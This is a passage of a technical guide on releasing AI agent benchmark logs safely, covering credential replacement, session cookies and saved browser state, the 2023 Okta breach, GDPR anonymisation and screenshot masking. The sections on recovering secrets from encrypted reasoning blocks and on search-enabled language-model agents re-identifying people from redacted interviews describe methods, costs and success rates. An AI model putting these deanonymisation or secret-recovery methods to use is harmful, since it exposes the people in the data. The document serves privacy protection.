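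*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) uses the fake-value approach. Its sanitisation step replaces credentials with synthetic values in the same format, target hostnames with made-up domains, and IP addresses with addresses from a range reserved for documentation. Each tool call keeps its structure and meaning. An informed reader can also recognise the reserved addresses as stand-ins. Most fake keys can't be recognised this way, and a scanner may flag them, so a publisher who uses them should say so in a redaction manifest, a published list of what was removed or replaced, by type, count and reason.

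A fake credential must also be random. If the publisher changes only a few characters of a real password, readers can work out the original. Xia and Park draw each fake at random from all values with the same format, so it reveals nothing about the original except the features they chose to keep, such as its length and prefix. These features reveal very little about an API key of standard length, but knowing a password's length helps someone guess it, so a fake password should have a different length from the original.

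Hashing looks safer than it is. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody can practically run it in reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. Anna Berg's password is a word, a punctuation mark and two digits. With 100,000 words, 32 punctuation marks and 100 two-digit endings, there are

100,000 × 32 × 100 = 320 million

possibilities. A computer that tests a billion guesses a second gets through them in about a third of a second. The same computer would need more than 10¹⁹ years to try every random 20-character key made of letters and digits. Hashing therefore hides a long random key but not a short password, and a publisher who hashes everything will expose the weakest values.

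Adding a random string to the password before hashing, known as salting, doesn't solve this if the string is published too, because the attacker can add it to each guess. A keyed hash does better. Xia and Park use one for paths, email addresses and similar details:

*u* = HMAC*ₖ*(type ‖ value),

where *k* is a secret key, ‖ joins the two pieces of text, and *u* is the identifier that replaces the value. Without *k*, an outsider can't test guesses. They use a new key for each session, which stops readers from matching identifiers across sessions. For credentials, though, a numbered placeholder shows repeated use just as well and leaves no key to protect.

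### How many secrets get through

Suppose a group has 1,000 runs, and 50 of them each contain one live secret. The first pass catches 80% of the secrets, the second catches 60% of those left, and the third catches half of the rest.

| Pass | Secrets at the start | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The three passes together catch 96% of the secrets but leave 50 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 working ones in the release. If the group spot-checks 100 of the 1,000 runs at random, the chance that it sees neither secret is about 81%.

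The result depends on the second and third rates applying to the secrets that earlier passes missed, but groups are more likely to know how a filter performs on secrets in general. For example, a second filter might catch 30 of the original 50 secrets when run alone, which is also 60%. If its misses are unrelated to the first filter's, it should catch about six of the remaining ten and leave four. If all 30 are among the 40 that the first filter caught, it leaves ten. If the 30 include all ten that the first filter missed, it leaves none.

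Two pattern scanners are likely to miss the same secrets, since neither can read a screenshot or recognize a paraphrase. If the third filter also misses the same secrets, all ten remain after three passes. Adding a different kind of search, such as decoding encoded strings or reading the text in images, helps a publisher more than adding a second scanner. Planting fake secrets in each of the eight hiding places shows which filters miss the same ones.

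Measuring a filter by the share of secrets it removes can also make it look better than it is, because a single leak can make a run unsafe to release. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. When the filter replaced credentials with typed placeholders, 23.5% still leaked, or about 200 values, with at least one in every session. Most leaked because the filter missed values that were split up or embedded in other text. Simple format-preserving fakes leaked the same share, because a better replacement doesn't help when the filter misses the original value. Their full system, which also tracks variants of a value through the session, leaked none. It has not been tested on naturally occurring secrets in real company logs, which are likely to be messier.

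### Encrypted reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues recovered credentials and personal data from encrypted reasoning blocks, which can't be searched for such content. They recommend removing the blocks before release whenever the agent had access to secrets or private information. It is simpler to delete them every time, because the publisher often can't tell whether the agent had such access. Of the 704 sensitive items they found in the reasoning from real user sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in the reasoning after someone removed them from the visible text.

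An agent asked to clean up its own session rereads the conversation and may repeat, in its hidden reasoning, the credentials it is supposed to remove. Publishers should clean a copy of the log with separate software and leave the cleaning session out of the release.

Providers use different names for the blocks. Anthropic calls them thinking blocks. OpenAI's option is called reasoning.encrypted_content, according to a developer forum thread, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes encrypted strings that can be attached to a tool call or to ordinary text, and sometimes to empty text. A cleaning script that skips empty messages would miss the strings attached to empty text.

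Providers have since tightened their systems. Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues told the companies what they had done, and afterwards could no longer repeat it. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* lists four models whose blocks are tied to an account: Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It says this is partly to protect shared and leaked transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list. Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differently, by preventing earlier models from reading their blocks.

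These changes lower the risk, but publishers still need to delete the blocks. Protection varies by model, so the logs of a benchmark that compares several models will contain several kinds of block. Publishers also cannot recall copies if a provider's protection later fails.

Deleting thinking blocks matters only to someone who wants to continue a run from the middle, and redaction has often invalidated the blocks already. On Anthropic's newest models, a block is valid only if everything before it is unchanged, so replacing a password in step 1 invalidates every block after it. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets from a conversation to also remove every later thinking block. With Google's Gemini 3 models, a missing signature on a tool call in the current turn produces an error. A release without the blocks should therefore state that its logs are for reading and re-grading, and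 that anyone who wants to continue a run may have to restart it from the beginning.

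## Withholding login sessions and site states

If a group removed the password birch&48 from every file of the lamp run but left in the session cookie, anyone with the files could still use the cookie to get into Anna Berg's account. The cookie is stored in large files alongside her orders and addresses, so the group usually has to withhold those files entirely and publish something else that lets others set up the same task.

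### Why a copied session works

A web server handles each request separately, and an ordinary request for an account page does not identify the customer. So when Anna Berg logs in to an online shop, the shop generates a long random value, stores it with her customer number, and sends it to her browser in a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, and the shop uses the value to find her customer number and return her page.

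Anyone else who sends the same value gets the same page. They don't need her password or any code the shop sent to her phone at login, because she has already passed those checks. If a shop asks for a new code before a sensitive change, as this one does for address changes, it may still stop them from making that change, but by then they could have read the whole account.

Some sites instead issue a signed token containing the user's identity and the login's expiry time. The server checks the signature and needs no record of its own. Logging out of the lamp shop deletes the stored value, so every copy of the cookie stops working, including any that leaked. But a leaked signed token may keep working until it expires, unless the site also keeps a list of cancelled tokens. Researchers who test someone else's website often can't tell which method it uses, so they should log out of every account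 before a release and still withhold the session files.

### Files that can contain a session

Many harnesses log in once, save the session to a file and load that file at the start of each task. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation tool, has a function that exports this storage state, which includes cookies and other data that websites keep in the browser. Playwright's *Authentication* guide warns that the file "could be used to impersonate you or your test account". It strongly discourages adding the file to any code repository, even a private one, and recommends keeping it in a separate folder that Git ignores.

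That precaution covers only files shared through Git. If the group compresses its project folder and uploads it to a data host, the upload will include the session file. The guide also suggests saving the file in the test output folder when nobody needs it between runs, because Playwright empties that folder before each run. The folder isn't emptied after the last run, so it can still contain a session when the group releases its results. For tests that change data on the server, the developers recommend a separate account for each parallel process. Their example saves one file per account, so a group that runs eight processes would have eight session files to find.

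A browser profile is the folder in which a browser keeps its cookies, history, saved passwords and settings. If a researcher runs the agent in their own profile, anyone who gets the folder may also be able to open the researcher's email. ClawBench (Zhang et al.) avoids this by starting every run in a new container with a clean profile. The profile left at the end still contains the login sessions for any sites the agent logged in to.

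A network archive contains many copies of the session cookie because the browser attaches it to each request it sends to the shop. Deleting the login request can therefore leave hundreds of copies in the archive.

Recorder files log what the agent or a person did in the browser. The ClawBench recorder captures clicks, key presses, text input, scrolling and form submissions. A log of key presses can record a password one character at a time, so a search for the whole password, such as birch&48, would not find it.

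A snapshot of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, copies the most state. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved a running machine before each decision so that they could try several actions from the same starting point. Each snapshot stored the disk in one part and the state of the processor, memory and devices in another. After restoring a snapshot, they had to repair the network because the old connections were dead. A login can still work after that, since the browser only has to open a new connection and send the same cookie. Deleting the browser profile from the disk doesn't make such a snapshot safe, because the memory may also contain the cookie and anything the agent had just typed.

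### The Okta breach of 2023

A 2023 breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, shows the risk of sharing network archives. Okta's support staff routinely asked customers for these archives to reproduce browser faults. In its first notice, Okta (2023) acknowledged that the files can contain cookies and session tokens that an attacker can use to impersonate a valid user.

The company's security chief gave the full account two weeks later in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). Bradbury reported that an intruder had access to support files from 28 September to 17 October through a service account, an account meant for software, whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. The files belonged to 134 customers. The intruder used session tokens from some of the archives to take over the Okta sessions of five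 of those customers.

The first customer reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta did not close the account until 17 October. For 14 days, staff missed the downloads because they were checking the records of support cases, and the intruder had opened the files from another tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta then revoked the tokens in the archives it knew about, and revoked more two days later after finding further downloads. It also introduced a feature for administrators that requires a new login when the network changes.

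Bradbury does not say how many of the stolen files were archives with working tokens, so five out of 134 is not a reliable estimate of how often such a theft succeeds. The tokens did, however, work for someone who had only the files. The intruder had to break into a private support system to get these archives, whereas anyone can download a public benchmark release.

Okta was also better able to respond than most research groups because it had issued the tokens and could cancel them itself. A group that tests agents on a hundred websites would have to log out of a hundred accounts and rely on each site to end the session properly.

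### What the pages reveal after the login expires

Cookie expiry solves the problem of session state, but it doesn't remove private data from saved site state. After every cookie from the lamp run has expired, the network archive may still contain Anna Berg's account page as the shop sent it, with her phone number and past purchases. The database copies still contain the other customers' records.

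Site state can be confidential even when it names nobody. One task in WebArena Verified, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, is to find the number of successful orders a shop received in each month from January to May 2023. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives the correct answer as 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5. Those figures are harmless for a demonstration shop, but if the shop belonged to a real company, the agent's final answer alone would reveal five months of order counts, and nothing in it would trigger a secret scanner. Draft announcements, private code and unreleased prices pose the same problem.

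One file can contain both login sessions and site state. Some web applications store session records in their main database, so a copy made during a run may include values that still give access to accounts. The sites built for *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) keep the shopping basket, favourites and login in the browser's own storage, so a storage-state export from them would also show what a customer was about to buy. A publisher therefore has to check each file for both.

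### Withholding by default

Under a policy they call "redaction-by-default", Zhong and colleagues withhold sensitive files whether or not a scanner has found a problem in them. The policy excludes plaintext credentials, API keys, access tokens, cookies, raw browser sessions, storage-state exports, headers from external services, unredacted request and response logs, and any remote-service records that contain credentials.

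They allow hashes, manifests, validation status and redaction metadata in place of these items. They don't specify which replaces which, but the lamp run shows what each could do.

If the group publishes a hash of the withheld network archive and later shows the archive to a reviewer, the reviewer can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since the release. The archive's contents are much harder to guess from a hash than a password is, because an archive full of long random values has too many possible contents to try. But the hash doesn't show what the archive contains, and it is useless to anyone who never sees the archive.

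A manifest describes the conditions of the run. Zhong and colleagues record the task, the environment image, the reset method, the grader version and, for websites, the browser and session settings. For the lamp task, the manifest might state that the agent starts logged out, with one customer account and one open order for a desk lamp. An outsider can recreate that starting point without the group's cookie.

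Validation status shows whether the run passed the checks on its records, such as whether it has a final grade. Redaction metadata shows what the group removed, so that readers don't mistake a deleted header for one that never existed. Readers have to trust the group on both, and the manifest is the only one of the four stand-ins they can use without the group's help.

The policy is cautious, which suits session files because nobody needs the original cookie to check a result. Network logs are harder to withhold because WebArena Verified uses them to grade many tasks. According to ServiceNow, tasks that involve navigating or changing something typically need these logs, while tasks that only retrieve information may not. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that an agent using programming interfaces instead of a browser could create a requested forum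 post, but the official grader would not count it as a success because the expected browser request was missing. Outsiders who re-graded a release without network logs would get false failures for the same reason.

A group can usually avoid this without publishing the full archive. According to ServiceNow, the grader uses each request's address, method and response status. The group can therefore try removing the cookies, other headers and page contents, then grade the reduced file. If the grade is unchanged, the group can release the reduced file once someone has checked the addresses for tokens and order numbers. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' rule, which excludes only unredacted logs.

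### Replacing private state with something publishable

A group has much less to withhold if the accounts and records were invented. It can create them in several ways, which differ in how closely they resemble real use, what they cost, and how far the environment drifts after the original run.

| Substitute | Fidelity | Cost | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted site | A complete application, without a live site's defences | Large downloads and some setup | Low while the files stay available |
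| Mock site | Only the functions that its builders included | High to build, low to run | Low |
| Synthetic account on a live site | A real site with an invented user | Creating, maintaining and closing accounts | High |
| Seed data with a reset script | Depends on how realistic the invented records are | Writing the script and resetting between runs | Low |
| Live site with the final request blocked | Real up to the last step | A person must prepare each task | High |

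**Self-hosted sites.** WebArena Verified runs applications, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting program GitLab, on the researcher's computer. Its configuration example includes the username and password for a demonstration copy of GitLab. Publishing these credentials is safe as long as they only give access to a copy on the reader's own machine. If the reader puts that copy on a public server, anyone who has read the documentation can log in.

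Size used to be a serious obstacle because the original GitLab installation took up more than 100 GB. In February 2026 the developers released images up to 92% smaller. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) release page, the new images also accept a header that logs the agent in automatically, which removes the need to distribute a saved session.

Self-hosting reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, covered only 789 of the benchmark's 812 tasks because its team could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. A local copy can also contain real people's words. The sites in the original WebArena contain content from real websites, so names on the pages still need checking.

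**Seed data and reset scripts.** A self-hosted site is useful for repeated tests only if every run starts from the same records. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which used 165 tasks, reset the websites and created new login sessions before evaluation. Others can do the same with a script and a test account. For the lamp task, the group could publish a script that creates a fictional customer, adds one order with the old address and logs in. Each reader who runs the script then gets a new cookie for their own copy of the shop.

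Emelyanov and colleagues built six simplified mock sites, for shopping, books, groceries, rail tickets, hotels and documents. The accounts, payment cards and passenger records are all synthetic, and the payment page contacts no outside service. Each run has its own address, data and event log.

The event log also makes database copies unnecessary for grading. When an agent adds an item to the basket, the site records the item and the quantity. The grader compares these events with the task's conditions and never reads the page. A group can publish such a log more safely than a full network archive, but should still check its free text.

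Booking sites reject past dates, so a task with fixed dates eventually stops working even if the site's software never changes. WebPageBench moves all the dates in a task's instruction and grading conditions forward by the same number of days. This keeps the task usable, but outsiders no longer run exactly the original instruction.

The greater loss is in realism. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that the mock sites have no anti-bot defences, real payments or changing content. The sites also can't support a task that spans two browser sessions, because the login and basket are in the browser's storage. Building them takes considerable work; the paper credits eight people in addition to its five authors. Running all 152 tasks is cheap, however, at about $3 to $76 in model fees for each configuration with a listed price.

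ClawBench runs agents on live websites under an invented identity. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same fictional person's details, a payment card that doesn't work and a disposable email address. This protects real people but not the accounts, which the websites treat like any others. A cookie from one of them may work until someone closes the account. The team still advises excluding credentials and secrets from the released recordings.

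The harness prevents real orders and applications by blocking the final request that would submit them. The person who records the reference run for a task also identifies this request. When an agent sends a matching request, the harness records its contents and stops it before it reaches the website. In the 153 human reference runs, the harness blocked every final request and no ordinary navigation. It blocked a request in 111 of the 1,224 agent runs.

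Zhang and colleagues sorted 177,687 other requests. Only 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and a manual check found none that had an irreversible effect. This is good evidence about these runs, but it doesn't cover every route an agent might take, because the harness blocks only a request that someone identified in advance. In step 4 of the lamp run, the agent saves the address in an unexpected way, which could produce a different request that the harness wouldn't block. The team therefore limits its safety claim to the requests it has checked and excludes tasks with several irreversible steps.

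Blocking the last request does little for privacy, because the website still receives everything the agent did earlier, such as signing up or searching. The recorded request may also contain the completed form, with name, address and card number together, so a group that used a real customer's details would have to withhold that file too.

A blocked request is weak evidence that a run succeeded. In one run on a cosmetics shop, the harness detected a checkout request while the address, city and phone fields were still empty. The grading model correctly marked the run as a failure.

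Live sites are useful because agents meet the obstacles they would meet in real use. Zhang and colleagues closely read 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight involved an anti-bot barrier, and five involved getting stuck at login or sign-up. Tests on mock sites can't measure the effect of anti-bot barriers. But a live site can change its layout or defences at any time, so nobody can expect to repeat a run exactly. The average model fee ranged from $0.11 to $7.51 per task, or about $17 to $1,150 for the whole benchmark. The models and tasks differ from those in WebPageBench, so the live websites explain only part of the higher cost.

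For most releases, a self-hosted site with seed data is the best choice. It can show real software in use, and outsiders can start from the same state without a private session. Live sites make sense when the claim is about the live web, but the release then has to rely more on the recording as evidence because a rerun can't provide it.

### Tasks lost to real accounts

Researchers may have to drop benchmark tasks that depend on real services. OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents, includes a few tasks that require Google Drive or a live website. Nguyen and colleagues used a revised version dated June 2026 to test whether agents with written tutorials also benefit from seeing the likely results of their actions. They left out eight Google Drive tasks because Google accounts and credentials had caused technical problems in the test environment. Two earlier studies had excluded the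 same tasks. They also dropped a Tripadvisor task after the site's bot detection blocked access, which left 360 of 369 tasks.

The nine missing tasks make little difference to the average. In its best configuration, the team's main method completed about 256 of the 360 tasks, or 71.0%. The score would have been 69.3% if it had failed all nine missing tasks and 71.7% if it had passed them all. The method's scores varied by a similar amount from run to run.

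The omission matters more for what the score covers, because eight of the nine omitted tasks involve Google Drive. The score is therefore poor evidence of how the agents would handle files there. Nguyen and colleagues disclose and explain the exclusions, and they publish the identifier of the blocked task. Readers can then compare scores on the same tasks, which they couldn't do if the paper gave only a percentage.

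Publishing a shared Google session would have been a poor fix because strangers could have changed the files between runs or locked everyone else out. A local file service with invented documents would be easier to share, but the benchmark would then test a different product, which would have to be disclosed.

### What to publish in place of each file

| State file | Risk | Publishable replacement |
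|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | Opens accounts, including ones unrelated to the test; reveals history and saved passwords | Browser version and settings, with a new profile for each run |
| Storage-state export | Lets a stranger act as the user; may reveal a basket or other saved data | Login script and a test account on a local site |
| Network archive | Repeats the session cookie and preserves private pages | Reduced archive with only the fields that the grader needs, after a test that the grade is unchanged |
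| Recorder file | Contains typed passwords and personal details, sometimes as single key presses | List of actions with placeholders for private text |
| Blocked final request | Contains a completed form, possibly with address and payment details | The same form with an invented user's details and no credentials |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Preserves the disk and memory, including active logins | Build instructions, or a clean image made before any private login |
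| Database copy | Reveals every account, order and message; may include sessions | Seed data and reset script, with the before-and-after values that the grader checks |

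## Anonymising people and organisations in text and screenshots

Other details in the lamp run could identify Anna Berg even after her name is replaced. A publisher of real people's sessions has to check whom readers could still recognise after the names are removed.

### What European law counts as anonymous

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, data are pseudonymised when nobody can link them to a specific person without additional information. Whoever holds that information must store it separately and protect it, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Pseudonymisation*. If the lamp group writes "Customer 1" for Anna Berg, the additional information is the list that links the two. Utrecht University's *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?* points out that removing direct identifiers does not necessarily meet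 this definition, because other details may still identify someone indirectly.

According to the text in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, information is anonymous only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but pseudonymised data remain personal data. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a publisher must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the publisher or anyone else to identify them. VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data* lists the cost of identification as one factor. A dataset that was once anonymous may therefore stop being anonymous if identification becomes cheaper.

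Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, gave the consultancy Deloitte coded survey responses and kept the key. The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymisation can, in some circumstances, prevent such a recipient from identifying anyone, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*. The EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, takes the same approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). One dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

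The law is still changing. The consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026), the European Commission wrote its own reading of the ruling into a proposed law, but the Council of the EU rejected that reading in February.

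The ruling could help a group that sends coded logs to one known laboratory, but probably not one that releases them publicly, since anyone could download them, including Anna Berg's colleagues and neighbours.

### Whose data a trajectory contains

| Whose data | How they get into the record |
|---|---|
| The user | Account pages, instructions, form entries, the agent's notes |
| The annotator who records a demonstration or reference run | Computer account name in file paths, bookmarks, open tabs, typed text |
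| Third parties on screen | Message senders, other customers, colleagues in a shared document |
| Organisations | Names of internal systems, servers, projects and clients; unreleased prices |

The user and the annotator can consent to a release, but a screenshot may also show messages from people who were never asked. If a screenshot shows a neighbour's message to Anna Berg, the publisher should remove the message even if she has signed a consent form.

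The GDPR protects people, so a company's name is not personal data in itself. The publisher may still owe the company confidentiality under a contract, and naming an employer makes its employees easier to identify.

### How a few ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a reader knows that the person in a log is one of 100,000 people in an industry. The log reveals a role that 1 in 200 of them hold, a city where 1 in 50 live and a software tool that 1 in 20 use. The number of people expected to fit all three by chance is

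100,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.5.

The person in the log fits all three details. With 0.5 other matches expected, there is about a 61% chance that nobody else fits them, so the person is probably unique. One more detail that applies to 1 in 10 people cuts the expected number of other matches to 0.05 and raises that chance to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't. Of the 500 people with the role, perhaps one in five live in that city because a large employer is based there, and half of those use the tool because the employer requires it. That leaves 50 people. Details that rarely go together instead make a person easier to single out.

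Even when the three details together match only one person or organisation, a reader still has to find a page that connects those details to a name. That search used to take hours.

### Models that identify people from redacted transcripts

Language models with web search can now do much of the work of identifying people in anonymised text. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and had a model pick out the 24 that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for each publication and rated the candidates it found. For seven interviews it gave a candidate its highest rating, and Li confirmed six of these matches by hand. Some of the works were theses, which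 have only one author, so finding the thesis identified the interviewee.

Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Under a legal test that considers cost, it is hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a different agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It gave names for 11, nine of which the team judged correct, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Neither study had a list of the interviewees, so both relied on the researchers' own judgement of the matches.

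To get firmer numbers, Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and asked the agent for a name. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. They note that these users are much easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym.

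The success rate is far lower when nobody picks out the promising interviews first. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. It found 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counted 53 in the same interviews, but it also accepted a match to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Even at a rate of 3% or 4%, the publisher doesn't know in advance which people will be affected.

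Wen and Li then built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. They used a model to turn facts from those pages into invented workplace interviews that described employers and publications without naming them. Reviewers redacted the identifiers that remained, and the team blocked results from the forum during the test.

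The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training, so a person can be identifiable even if the relevant web page has since disappeared. When a search returned the person's name, the models gave the right answer in 91% of cases.

How easily a person can be found depends heavily on their work. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute this to professors' publications, which search engines index and few other people share. Software developers who contribute to public projects leave a similar public record. But the 822 people had all put themselves online, so these rates don't apply to the general public.

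### How well redaction works

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the invented interviews. In each of these, at least one configuration had identified the person, so the starting identification rates are high.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Standard software masks names | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Software masks names, then a model paraphrases the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
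| A trained model finds identifying passages, which are then removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names is the usual method for large public datasets. It reduced identification on average, but at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking software looks for names and similar items, but the models could identify someone from a job described together with a project and its dates.

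False details worked better, but some models noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and identified the person anyway. False details also make the record less accurate and may point an attacker to a stranger, which Wen and Li warn moves the harm to someone else.

Telling the model not to identify anyone lowered the average to 21.6%. This helps a company that runs a model, but a publisher can't rely on it because the attacker chooses the instructions.

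Li, Wen and Li's system, AURA, offers a better compromise. It uses a model with web search to work out which details could identify the speaker, then masks those passages and generates several replacements. It keeps the version that reveals least about the speaker's identity, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses least information. The team tested AURA against three attacking models on their 53 identifiable interviews. Standard name masking left 26 to 40 people identifiable, depending on the attacker. The versions of AURA that adapted to each interview left zero to seven.

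These versions of AURA also removed useful information. The team measured how many links between an interviewee's background and what they said a model could still recover from the rewritten text. The model recovered about 96% after name masking, but only 72% to 76% after these versions of AURA. In an agent log, the lost information could include the instruction that shows whether the agent broke a rule. A publisher who rewrites a log this heavily should check that the evidence for each claim is still there.

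Tianshi Li is an author of three of these four studies. All four use text in which people talk about themselves or their interests, and none tests agent logs. A single lamp order contains much less biographical detail than an interview, but months of one developer's sessions could contain more. The studies give good reason to distrust name masking, but a publisher can't use them to estimate what share of the people in a set of trajectories a model would identify.

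### From consent to human review

**Consent.** *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of getting consent before recording. It collected 22,625 demonstrations from people working on their own computers. These annotators first signed a form that explained what the software would record, including the screen, their actions and system information. The form also forbade them to record anything private.

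The dispute over Anthropic's interviews shows how a consent process can create the wrong expectations. According to Li, the interviewer assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could easily have understood this as a promise of anonymity. When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A consent form should state that the recording will be public, that nobody can recall the copies and that software may be able to identify the person.

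A group often doesn't know what it will publish when it records people's data. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the European regulators' guidelines on research data allow broad consent at the start to be combined with separate consent for later projects. The group could therefore ask for consent before recording and again when it can show people the files it intends to release.

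Consent also affects who ends up in the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't include people who understood the risks and declined. They accept this bias, which is reasonable, but a benchmark made only from volunteers' recordings may contain too few tasks from jobs that involve confidential work.

**Capture rules.** The safest way to protect a private window is not to record it. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two expert auditors at a logistics company to learn the rules behind their decisions. The recording software masked passwords, skipped websites on a configurable blacklist and stored everything locally. The auditors had to opt in.

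A blacklist excludes only the sites that someone remembered to add. If it lists the auditors' webmail but not their bank, the recorder will capture the bank's pages when they visit them. For a planned task, a list of permitted applications is safer. The lamp group could allow only the shop, open it in a new browser profile under a separate computer account, and turn off notifications so that no private message appears during a run.

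Contributors should be able to redact a recording on their own machine before anyone else receives it, so that the research group never holds the unredacted file and can't leak it. Wang and colleagues' software sent no data until the annotator uploaded it. Before uploading, annotators could review the video, the actions and the accessibility tree (a text description of the elements on the screen).

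The donation tool described in Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* accepts only sessions on public, openly licensed code. It removes paths, usernames and secrets locally, shows the contributor what it removed and sends the file only after the contributor confirms. A maintainer reviews the donation before it becomes public. Contributors should read the remaining text as well as the list of removals, since a name that the software missed won't be on the list.

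If the group replaces Anna Berg's name with "Customer 1", it has to do so everywhere. Her name may appear as anna.berg in an email address, annaberg in a file path, "AB" in a profile icon and "Ms Berg" in a screenshot. If the group misses one, a reader can match it with "Customer 1" on the same page and undo all the other replacements. It helps to list each person's variants first, then apply the list to the text, file names, page structure and images.

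The same applies to organisations. Zha and colleagues describe the company only as a major logistics carrier and use invented names, such as AuditPlatform, for three of its internal systems. These names keep the decision rules readable while hiding the real system names. They may not hide the company, because every author lists SF Express, a logistics company, as their affiliation.

Using the same stand-in across runs can make a person easier to identify. If Anna Berg is "Customer 1" in 50 runs, a reader can combine her city from one run with her job from another and her purchases from a third, as in the calculation above. The group should give her a new stand-in for each run unless its analysis has to follow her across runs. It should also store the list of stand-ins separately from the release, or destroy it when nobody needs it.

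After each task was uploaded, Wang and colleagues had team members review it by hand and used GPT-4o to rate its sensitivity from "none" to "high". They rejected tasks that contained private information.

The model sometimes gave a "high" rating because an empty password field was on the screen. Human reviewers usually recognised these false alarms, but their work took longer and their judgements could vary. Wang and colleagues describe the model's input as task descriptions, actions and written observations. If it receives nothing else, it could miss a name in a screenshot that no observation mentions, so the human reviewer needs to look at the screenshots too.

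A group can also test the cleaned records before release by asking a model to identify people from them. Li, Wen and Li recommend using several attacking models, because one may identify someone whom another misses. The group should get the participants' agreement before running this test. Running a downloadable model locally keeps the full record in-house, although the search queries are still sent outside.

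### Screenshots

A screenshot can reveal identities that were removed from the text. It may show a face, a company logo or a map as well as names, and a long run can contain hundreds of screenshots. The three common ways to anonymise them each remove some information that agents learning from pixels could use.

Text recognition software finds the words in an image and their positions, so a program can search for names. It can miss small, faint or partly hidden text, and it won't recognise a face. The demonstrations in OpenCUA average about 19 steps. If a name appears in 19 screenshots and the software has an independent 1% chance of missing it in each, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. In practice the misses cluster, because software that misses a name in a page header once will probably miss it there every time. A reviewer who finds one missed name should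 check every image with the same layout.

Some publishers might release only the text recognised in a screenshot and leave out the image. This makes review easier, but it removes the icons, colours and layout. An agent that works from screenshots can't learn from the text alone, and a reader can't tell whether a button was visible when the agent failed to click it.

To mask a name in a screenshot, the publisher should replace the pixels with a solid box, since software can sometimes recover blurred text and a box on a separate layer can be removed. The publisher should also mask the name in the page structure, where it would otherwise remain as text.

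A mask leaves the rest of the layout intact, but it can hide what the agent had to read. If the lamp task requires choosing between two saved addresses and both are under black boxes, the correct click looks like a guess. An agent trained on many such images may also learn to associate black boxes with places to click. Replacing each address with an invented one in the same font and position avoids both problems, but it takes more work, and the publisher must say that the image has been altered.

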